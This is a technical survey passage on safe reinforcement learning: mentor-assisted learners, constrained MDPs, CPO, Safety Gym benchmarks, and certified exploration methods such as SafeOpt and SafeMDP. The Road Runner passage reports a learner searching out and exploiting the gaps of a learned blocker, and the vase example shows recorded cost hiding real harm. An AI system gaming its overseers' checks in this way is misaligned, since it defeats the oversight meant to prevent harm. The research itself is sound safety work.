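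Small risks compound quickly over many rounds. With a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, the chance of lasting 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 rounds it is about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 rounds, the learner must keep the risk in each round to about one in a million. The total risk has to shrink as the task gets longer, whereas an ordinary regret guarantee only requires the average to shrink.

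The learner never sees these payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor's answers are therefore its only feedback.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. They want both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They first show that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any learner that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one.

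To see why, imagine a dial with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in another. Over a million rounds the dial stops at random points, and the learner may ask the mentor for help 1,000 times. It learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the learner's chance of surviving is about one in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive because it knows the safe action in every section.

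The learner fails on the dial because the mentor's policy has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that a learner could master in a setting without catastrophes. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard it is to learn when an adversary picks the situations. Finite VC dimension, a less demanding condition, is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on a few cases. Under either condition, their algorithm's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks a question both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

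### When the learner asks

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round, it draws a policy at random according to these weights. It then looks through the past situations where it asked for help due to unfamiliarity and the mentor chose the action this policy now proposes. If even the most similar of these is too different from the current situation, it asks the mentor for help. It also asks occasionally at random to keep checking the weights. The weights limit how often the algorithm acts differently from the mentor, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each of those actions can be.

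This works only if an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. More precisely, suppose the learner is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′. The assumption is that its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from its chance with the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. The learner needn't know L, but it must be able to measure the distance.

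The 2025 paper illustrates the assumption with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a learner that compared spots by size alone could treat two very different cases as nearly the same. To place such cases far apart, the measure of similarity has to reflect whatever makes a case dangerous. Plaut and colleagues admit that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

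### Earning reward as well

A useful learner has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary reward to the problem, in a world where the learner's actions affect what happens next, some changes are permanent, and nothing is reset. The learner and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's. If the learner makes a ruinous choice that the mentor avoids, its regret includes the reward it loses in every later round.

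Plaut and colleagues prove that average regret per round still goes to zero and that the learner still asks for help less and less often. They connect this to avoiding catastrophe by counting as a catastrophe any action that sends the learner somewhere the mentor's action would not have. If the total chance of this over T rounds is δ, the learner loses at most about δ × T points from such actions, or δ per round. An algorithm that drives the total chance of catastrophe to zero therefore drives the average loss to zero. The proof again needs local generalization, this time for where actions lead, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state must have similar consequences.

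According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier guarantee of this kind covered infinitely many states. Earlier work with mentors assumed a finite number, so that a learner could eventually ask about every one.

The guarantee requires the algorithm to ask many questions, though. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the algorithm would ask in about 3% of a million rounds when one number describes the situation, 53% when ten do and 93% when a hundred do. A camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

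### A person who blocks bad actions

A mentor can also watch the learner act and step in only when it is about to do something catastrophic. *Trial without Error*, a 2017 paper by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, tested this on three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own shields in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

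A person watched the learner play for about four hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The researchers then trained a second network on the person's decisions, and this network took over the blocking for the rest of training.

In the two games with simple catastrophes, the method prevented all of them without stopping the learner from learning to play. A comparison learner that only received a penalty after each catastrophe kept causing them. After this learner had learned to avoid catastrophes, it rarely encountered one, and its network gradually lost what it had learned about them.

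*Road Runner* was harder because learners can gain points by losing a life late in the first level and replaying it, so getting past the block was rewarded. The blocking network reduced deaths but didn't eliminate them, because the learner found situations in which the network failed to detect the danger. Training a learner against a fixed blocker amounts to a search for the blocker's mistakes whenever those mistakes bring reward.

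Human time is the other obstacle. Suppose the blocking network needs 1,000 examples of a dangerous action, and the learner attempts one every 10,000 moves. Someone has to watch 10 million moves, which takes nearly 280 hours at ten moves a second. If the learner attempts the action a tenth as often, the watching takes ten times as long. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments.

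### How good the mentor has to be

Blocking requires a person to recognise a dangerous action, while a mentor who chooses actions only has to avoid taking one. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is better where people can recognise the danger, since it interferes less with the learner. But in complicated settings, they expect some disasters to require long, odd sequences of actions that a person would never stumble on and might not recognise as dangerous when watching. For example, an experienced plant operator may never have opened three valves in the order that causes an explosion, yet not know that this order is dangerous.

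That advantage disappears if the mentor is likely to take the dangerous action. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem explicitly excludes actions chosen by the mentor. If the learner stops at the shore of a frozen lake and asks a driver what to do, a driver who doesn't know the ice is thin may drive onto it. This weakness is serious because the learner asks for help in unfamiliar situations, many of which will be unfamiliar to the mentor too.

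Ordinary mistakes by the mentor also limit what the learner can achieve, because the learner is guaranteed only to match the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of disaster in each round, a learner that matches it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. A mentor that is safe but mediocre is less of a problem. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that, in worlds with finitely many states, the learner can reach the best possible reward even though its mentor does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

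The proofs also assume that the mentor is always available and follows one fixed policy. Real mentors get tired and change their minds, and a surgeon can't answer a question in the half second before a robot's cut. A learner that could reliably identify the actions it might be unable to undo could save some of the mentor's time by asking only about those, but it would still need a mentor who can be trusted with them. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the system.

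## Limits on average harm

A mentor who is almost always safe is hard to find, and many harms don't require one. If a warehouse robot occasionally scuffs a box, its owners can count the damage, pay for it and tolerate it up to a point. For such harm, designers usually set a cost budget and let the learner look for the best policy within it.

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a budget d. If R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns in an average episode and C(π) is its average total cost, the problem is to

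maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A designer can also use several costs, such as one for collisions and one for wear, each with its own budget. If the problem is small and all the probabilities are known, a standard linear program can find the best policy without any learning. Its unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Kushwaha and colleagues show that total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, which makes the problem linear. A learner doesn't know the probabilities, so it needs another method.

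### A price on cost

The most common one, the Lagrangian method, turns the budget into a price λ on each unit of cost. The learner maximises reward − λ × cost, just as it would maximise any other reward. After each round of training, the program compares the average cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + α × (average cost − d), or zero if that is negative.

The number α sets how fast the penalty changes. While the learner's average harm is above the limit, the penalty rises and harmful actions become less attractive. When the harm is below the limit, the penalty falls. The designer chooses how much harm to allow, and the program searches for the penalty, unlike in the cliff example, where the penalty was fixed.

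Suppose a learner has two policies and may cause at most 25 units of harm per episode on average. Policy A earns a reward of 10 per episode and causes 40 units of harm, while policy B earns 6 and causes 10. A exceeds the limit, and B stays 15 units below it. If the learner tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, its average harm is exactly 25 and its average reward is 8. Using A more often would exceed the limit, and using it less often would reduce the average reward.

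So the best policy has to randomise. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time in a given state at a given step. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that a constrained problem may have no such policy.

The two policies tie when 10 − 40λ = 6 − 10λ, which gives λ = 4/30, or about 0.133. The learner prefers A when λ is below that value and B when it is above. At that value, both policies score about 4.67, and so does every mixture of them. A learner with the right λ could therefore choose A every time instead of flipping a fair coin.

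Half the episodes still have a cost of 40, which a limit on the average allows. If no episode was meant to exceed 25, the designer needs a stricter limit. Requiring every episode to stay within 25 leaves only policy B and a reward of 6. A compromise is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk, which *TRC* (2023) builds into a learning method. If the worst tenth of episodes may have an average cost of at most 25, the learner can use A in 5% of episodes and earns a reward of 6.2. This limit rules out most of the high-cost episodes that produced the extra reward from mixing the policies.

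### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method reacts to harm after it has happened. If the price starts at zero, the learner ignores cost at first and goes over budget until the price catches up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy used during training to stay within budget, or close to it. Their method, usually shortened to CPO, repeats three steps:

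1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Use the records to estimate how reward and cost would change if the policy changed slightly.
3. Among policies close to the current one, switch to the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within budget.

Two policies are close if their action probabilities differ little on average, as measured by the KL divergence. The trust region is the set of policies within a distance δ of the old policy. The method needs this restriction because the records describe only the states that the old policy visited. A robot that starts walking faster will reach corners at speeds for which it has no records.

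Achiam and colleagues prove how large the resulting error can be. They first describe an update that adds the worst possible error to the estimated cost. If the first policy is within budget, every later one will be too. However, this update would take steps too small to be practical, so CPO leaves out the extra margin and relies on the trust region. A new policy can then exceed the budget by up to

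√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change expected future cost in the worst-affected state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the excess could reach 140. But if each step costs at most 1, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ nearly 20,000 times smaller.

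The bound also assumes that the program computes the update exactly. In practice, as *TRC* describes, CPO replaces the curves for reward and cost with straight lines and uses a simple approximation of the KL divergence. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that in a similar method such errors can push an update over the limit. It uses two common remedies. The program shrinks each step until the new policy passes a check against the limit, and if no policy within reach satisfies the limit, it takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. C-TRPO, a 2025 method described in *CSPO* (2026), builds the cost limit into the measure of distance, so that the policy changes more cautiously near the limit. It also needs a recovery step when the policy already exceeds the limit.

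### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) tested these methods more broadly, with a set of simulated tasks that measure how well learners respect safety limits during training. In each task, one of three robots (a simple point-like one, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The arena may contain danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Its layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

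In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared five methods on the 18 tasks with hazards. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode. The methods were PPO and TRPO, which are widely used and ignore cost, versions of both with a Lagrangian penalty on cost, and CPO. The results below are averages over all 18 tasks, relative to plain PPO.

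| Method | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods, which subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, came close to the harm limit but gave up two thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but most of the harm above the limit remained. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the 2017 CPO paper, which Achiam also led. With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian methods earned about 5% of plain PPO's reward or less, so they limited harm without learning much of the task. Ray and colleagues ran each method only three times per task and tuned the settings by hand, so they caution against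 treating the scores as the best each method can do.

The last column is based on the *cost rate*, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. Ray and colleagues recommended it because it includes every unsafe step during training. A run that meets the budget on average has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that the later steps of a very long run can offset a bad start.

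A training run can meet its target cost rate and still do a lot of harm. The point robot and the car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a limit of 25 units per episode allows 250,000 unsafe steps in one run. Ray and colleagues say that learners like these, which keep no store of past experience and no model of their surroundings, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

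### When safe episodes offset unsafe ones

The way researchers add up costs can also make a learner seem to keep to its budget better than it does. With policies A and B, suppose the price starts at zero, α is 0.002 and the program updates the price after every episode. Each episode with A goes 15 over budget and raises the price by 0.03. After five episodes the price is 0.15, above the tie at 0.133, so the learner switches to B. B is 15 under budget, so the price drops to 0.12 and the learner returns to A. From then on it alternates between the two.

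Over 1,000 episodes, the learner uses policy A 502 times and policy B 498 times. If B's unused budget offsets A's excess, the total excess is only 60 units, or 0.06 per episode. Without offsetting, the excess is 502 × 15 = 7,530 units and grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The average of all the policies converges to the best mixture, but the learner never settles on it. Anyone who stops training and uses the latest policy has about an even chance of getting A, which is well over budget.

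For some time, the proofs for Lagrangian methods allowed this offsetting. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the results of a 2020 paper by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta. For algorithms that solve a linear program, the 2020 paper proved that total violation grew more slowly than the number of episodes, even without offsetting. For Lagrangian algorithms, it proved this only with offsetting, and it left open whether any of them could achieve the same guarantee without it. The 2023 paper is one of several that tried to close this gap.

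*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) tested whether the problem occurs in practice, using random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high reward tended to conflict with the safety limit. Without such a conflict, the learner can meet the limit easily and there is little to offset. The standard Lagrangian algorithms could build up violations in proportion to the number of episodes, as in the example with A and B, but versions with an extra term that steadies the learning did not.

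Counting violations without offsetting is a stricter test, but it is still based on each policy's *average* cost. A learner that tosses a fair coin before every episode to choose between a bad policy and a cautious one has no violation by this count, although it does almost exactly as much harm as the learner that alternates between them. The stricter count does rule out a long run of bad policies followed by an equally long run of cautious ones, which matters if the harm has to stay within budget at every stage of training.

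### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

To keep every policy it uses within a limit on average harm from the first episode, a learner needs enough evidence about a policy's harm before using it. Doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration (DOPE) works this way. Among algorithms that learn by acting under such a limit, DOPE is the only one that Wachi and colleagues list with a safety proof that covers training.

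DOPE counts how often it has taken each action in each state and what followed. It uses these counts to estimate rewards, harms and the chances of reaching each next state, with a margin of error for each estimate. The margins shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been taken in that state, like the visit-count bonus for curiosity. DOPE adds a margin to the estimated harm and a larger one to the estimated reward, so an unfamiliar action looks both more harmful and more rewarding than it would from the estimates alone. It plans with the most favourable plausible model of where actions lead, and the margin on harm is large enough to cover the error this may introduce. It chooses the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted harm is within the limit.

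Suppose a promising policy has a cost of 20, estimated from the records, with a margin of 8. Its pessimistic cost is 28, so with a budget of 25 DOPE can't use it yet. DOPE can use other policies that share some of the same actions, and the data from these may reduce the margin to 4. The pessimistic cost is then 24, so DOPE can try the policy for the first time. Optimistic reward estimates lead DOPE to collect that data instead of staying with policies whose results are already well estimated.

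At the start, the margins are so wide that there may be no policy that passes. DOPE therefore needs a fallback policy whose average cost is known and below the budget, and it uses only this policy for an initial period. The length of that period grows in proportion to S²AH⁴/(d − b)², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, d the budget and b the fallback policy's cost. One test, which involved streaming media through a buffer, had 21 possible buffer levels, two actions, ten steps per episode, a budget of 5 and a fallback policy with a cost of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes. Halving the gap between the fallback policy's cost and the budget would make the period four times as long.

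Bura and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set arbitrarily close to 1, every policy DOPE uses keeps expected harm within the limit. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode approaches zero. In the streaming test and another with three states, DOPE never exceeded the limit, while an algorithm with optimism but no pessimism far exceeded it. An earlier cautious algorithm also stayed within the limit but was so pessimistic that it used the fallback policy for long periods.

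These guarantees apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table. They cover only expected cost, so DOPE could settle on the coin toss between A and B, where half the episodes cost 40. Someone also has to supply the fallback policy and know its cost, which may be the hardest requirement to meet in a new setting.

### COX-Q

Large problems need neural networks, and the evidence that these methods are safe comes mostly from experiments rather than guarantees. Methods such as PPO and CPO learn only from experience collected by their latest policy. *Off-policy* methods also reuse old experience, so they need less new experience, and they can explore with a different policy from the one they are learning. The exploring policy may then exceed the budget even when the policy being learned stays within it.

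*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, ICLR 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that tries to keep costs within budget. It explores by shifting each action towards one that might earn more reward. If the learner's estimated cost is within budget, reward alone determines the direction of the shift. If not, COX-Q looks for a direction that lowers estimated cost without lowering estimated reward. It also limits the size of the shift. For example, if estimated cost is 22, the budget is 25 and the full shift would raise cost by 6, COX-Q makes half the shift. When recent costs have been over budget, it lowers the maximum shift.

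All of this depends on the estimates of harm, which tend to be too low because a learner looking for less harmful actions will favour those whose harm it has underestimated. COX-Q therefore uses several networks to estimate the range of possible harm and, in some tasks, discards the lowest estimates.

In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept training costs near or below the budget, especially in the middle and later stages. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, it underestimated them early on and exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that poor cost estimates, more than the exploration rule, are the main obstacle when harm is rare. This limitation is serious because rare harm is often the kind people most want to prevent.

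They also trained driving policies in a simulator for 512,000 steps in each of three scenarios: overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. They compared COX-Q with four other methods, including CAL, which estimates costs cautiously, and a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without enforcing a cost limit during training. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. Unsafe events in training are collisions and instances of driving off the road, excluding those in the first 1% of steps.

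| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions in testing, and fewer than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. But it had more unsafe events in training than CAL in all three scenarios, so its safer final policy came with about 16% more harm during training than CAL's. The evidence is thin, because each method had only one training run per scenario.

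These drives don't show that COX-Q can meet a strict budget. Each crash had a cost of 10 and the budget was 0.01, which allows about one crash in a thousand drives, ignoring discounting. The finished policy collided or left the road in 103 of 2,000 overtaking drives, about one in 19. Li and colleagues chose this tiny budget to keep the learner in the region it treats as unsafe and test how it explores there. They say overtaking is especially hard because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling.

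### Who sets the cost and the budget

Every method in this section takes the cost function and the budget as given. Safety Gym supplies a cost for each unsafe step but leaves the limit to the designer. Its own experiments used a limit of 25 for both a small robot and a four-legged one, and combined all the hazards into a single cost. By default, a step touching a vase counts the same as a step in a danger zone, so the learner can use its whole budget on whichever harm earns the most reward. Separate budgets would prevent this, but someone would have to choose each one.

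Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints only move the design problem from the reward to the cost function, where a bad design is no better. They argue that a program can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards. Researchers have since applied this idea to language models. Ray and colleagues also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against hitting people is useful whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. Learning costs and reusing them across tasks make known harms easier to specify, but neither helps with a harm that nobody has thought to include.

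In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, the arena contains a vase, but the cost function doesn't penalise hitting it. A robot could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. Penalising other harms could even make this more likely. Suppose the shortest route to the goal crosses a danger zone and the only detour goes through the vase. With no penalty for entering the zone, the robot takes the short route and leaves the vase alone. Once the penalty is high enough, the robot takes the detour, and its recorded cost falls to zero while it knocks the vase over in every episode.

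## Widening a set of behaviour known to be safe

A cost budget allows some harm, such as a scuffed box, as long as the average stays low. But an engineer tuning a drone may not be able to accept even one crash, so she needs evidence that a new setting is safe before the drone flies with it.

Certified exploration uses results from similar settings as evidence that an untried setting is safe. The learner starts by trying only a few settings already known to be safe. If one of them is safe by a wide margin, settings very close to it should be safe too, so the learner adds them to its safe set. It can then try these and use the results to add more. Much of this work builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015.

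### How one measurement certifies its neighbours

Suppose the engineer can adjust one parameter, x, and scores each flight by how steadily the drone flew. In SafeOpt, a value of x is safe if its true score is at least a threshold h, and the best value is the one with the highest score.

To certify a setting that nobody has tried, the learner needs two more numbers. One is a lower bound on the score at a setting already in the safe set, low enough that the true score is very probably above it despite the noise in each flight. The other is L, the most that the score can change per unit of x, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

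lower bound at x − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Let h be 0 and L be 2, and suppose that flights at x = 0 give a lower bound of 0.6. Turning the dial by 0.3 can reduce the score by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, to 0, so every setting up to 0.3 passes. The learner then flies at 0.3 and gets a lower bound of 0.4. The dial would have to turn at least another 0.2 for the score to fall from 0.4 to 0, so the safe set now extends to 0.5. If flights at 0.5 give a lower bound of 0.1, the next extension is only 0.05. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the threshold, and if L and the bounds are right, the learner never crosses it.

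SafeOpt gets its bounds from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any group of points follow a joint normal distribution, and nearby points usually have similar values. After some noisy measurements, the Gaussian process gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and large far from them. The lower and upper bounds are the estimate minus and plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

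The learner also has to decide which certified setting to try next. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) explains that SafeOpt considers only settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. A setting might be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any setting. It might enlarge the safe set if a score equal to its upper bound would certify a new setting. For example, suppose that before the flight at 0.3, the upper bound there is 1. A score of 1 would extend the safe set to 0.8, so 0.3 is a candidate. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds. Like DOPE, it uses pessimistic estimates of safety and optimistic estimates of potential gain.

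### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues applied a modified SafeOpt to a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor, in what they call the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. The controller had two gains. One set how strongly the drone tilted in response to its distance from a target, and the other in response to its speed. In each experiment the target moved by 1 metre, and the score depended on the next five seconds of flight.

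The drone started with gains that were stable but performed poorly. The researchers set the threshold slightly below that performance, because the algorithm can't certify any nearby gains as safe without some initial margin. It could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that would certainly crash the drone. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with one of the unstable combinations, because the Gaussian process was least certain about those.

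Over 30 experiments, the modified SafeOpt never tried gains that performed below the threshold. It first stayed close to the initial gains, then moved further away to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. The gains it chose made the drone respond quickly and smoothly.

The bounds in this test were two standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the Gaussian process is exactly right, a setting that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty such settings with independent errors would give about a 50% chance of at least one failure. The real risk was lower because many settings passed comfortably. Still, bounds of this width limit the risk of each flight, not of the whole series.

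The score is also only a stand-in for safety. Unstable controllers usually score badly, but a high score doesn't rule out harm. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig's *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that a controller with high gains may follow its course accurately on average and still overshoot, or demand more from the motors than they can give. The paper's version of the algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, keeps a separate measure for each constraint, such as the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during the flight. It tries only settings that pass on every measure.

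### Getting there and getting back

An engineer can switch from one pair of gains to any other between flights, but a Mars rover has to drive across all the ground between two places, and it may reach a place where it can stand safely but can't safely leave.

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed allowing only policies that let the agent return from every state it visits. Their method has to solve a large linear program at every step, which takes a lot of computation even for small problems.

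Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this requirement with SafeOpt's certificates at a lower computational cost. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a location to its safe set only if the location passes three tests:

- *Safety*: the lower bound at some location already in the set, minus L times the distance, is at least h.
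- *Reachability*: the learner can get there from the current set in one move.
- *Returnability*: some route leads back to the current set, and every location on it has passed the safety test.

Suppose a rover on a plateau can roll down a steep step but can't climb back up it. The ground below is flat, so it passes the safety test, and the rover can reach it in one move. But the ground is added to the safe set only if the rover can also get back, for example by a gentle ramp on which it has certified every square. Otherwise the rover stays on the plateau.

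To check routes in this way, SafeMDP needs an exact model of where each move leads, and only the safety measure is unknown. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the learner never enters an unsafe location during exploration. With the same probability, it will also find, to a chosen accuracy and after finitely many measurements, everything that any algorithm could certify from the same start. Both results assume that the model is exact, that L is valid and that the starting set is safe, with routes between all its locations.

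SafeMDP was tested in a simulation built on a height map of Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in 1-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the threshold was set at 25 degrees for caution, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. The rover started on fairly flat ground, near a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. Each version ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move.

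| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No returnability test | Soon got stuck with no safe route to its next target |
| No safety test | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for locations that might enlarge the set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

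The comparison shows that a rover needs both the safety test and the returnability test. It says less about the theorem, because the researchers used much narrower bounds than the proof requires. The proof sets the bounds at √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 × γ × ln³(t/δ).

Here B limits how irregular the safety measure can be, γ is the most information that t measurements could provide, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With δ at 5%, t at 1 and γ at 1, the second term alone is about 8,000, which puts the bounds about 90 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so wide that a rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which makes the bounds about 1.4 standard deviations, and aimed to limit the risk at each iteration rather than over all iterations together. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety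 and good exploration on a map with 1-metre squares.

### A faster way to update the bounds

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so an update with ten times as many measurements takes about a thousand times as long. This is a serious problem for a rover with a small onboard computer.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety of each grid square from the measurements taken within a distance λ of it. The algorithm stores a few running totals for every square, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, so updates don't slow down as measurements accumulate.

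The lower bound is this average minus a margin with two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other, L × λ, stays fixed because the average includes neighbouring squares whose true safety may differ. Murali and colleagues use L = 0.08 and λ = 1, so their margin can never fall below 0.08. A smaller λ would lower this minimum, but fewer measurements would then count towards each square. They say that their algorithm needs more iterations than its rival because it is more cautious, although each iteration is far quicker.

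CoLSafe-MDP provably stays safe throughout with high probability and eventually follows a near-optimal policy within the certified area. In a test on Martian terrain, it explored in 0.79 seconds with no unsafe moves, while SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm that uses Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and made one unsafe move.

The claim that CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP is doubtful, and seems less secure than the reported gain in speed. The paper reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the 40 by 40 grid had only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison also stops enlarging its safe set early by design, once the best policy it can find leads back into the set.

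### Checking a policy against many possible models

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP certify one square at a time on a grid where the result of every move is known. A racing car moves through continuous space, and the learner must also find out how the car responds to steering. In such problems, the learner has to predict where a whole policy will take the machine and what harm it will do on the way. Researchers usually state the limit on this harm as an expected-cost budget for each episode.

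The cautious approach is to build a model of the machine, work out which other models are consistent with the data, and use only policies that stay within budget in the worst of them. ActSafe, an algorithm that Yarden As and colleagues published in 2025, does this with a Gaussian process or similar model. It only gathers information in its first episodes, then switches to earning reward. But finding the worst of infinitely many models is generally too hard for a computer. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods resort to approximations, which the original guarantees don't cover.

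Their own algorithm, SBSRL, checks each policy against a finite number of models:

1. Before learning starts, it draws M complete models of how the machine moves from a Gaussian process centred on a prior model, which may come from a simulator or from old data.
2. Before each episode, it updates the Gaussian process with all the data so far. Wherever one of the M models makes a prediction outside the new bounds, it moves the prediction to the nearest bound.
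3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be within a slightly reduced budget in *every* one of the M models, and the policy must pass through enough uncertainty to be worth running.
4. It runs this policy for one episode and returns to step 2. When no policy meets both conditions, it drops the demand for uncertainty and returns the best policy within budget.

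Suppose the reduced budget is 10 and a fast policy costs 6, 7, 8, 9 and 13 in five models. The average is 8.6, so a learner that used only the average would accept the policy. SBSRL rejects it because its cost in the fifth model is over the budget. If later data show that the fifth model overestimated how far the car skids, step 2 corrects that model. The policy's cost in it may then drop to 9, which would allow SBSRL to use the policy.

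SBSRL requires a policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, instead of adding a curiosity bonus whose weight a designer would have to choose. If the policy with the highest reward falls short of this minimum, the learner gives up some reward to reach it; otherwise the requirement changes nothing. The learner cannot trade safety for information, because the safety constraint is a separate condition.

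### How many models are enough

The safety proof needs at least one of the M models to be close to the real machine. If the real machine and one model never differ by more than a small amount ζ in predicting any of the numbers that describe the next state, a policy's expected costs in the two differ by at most

Δ = ζ × √n × T² × C / σ.

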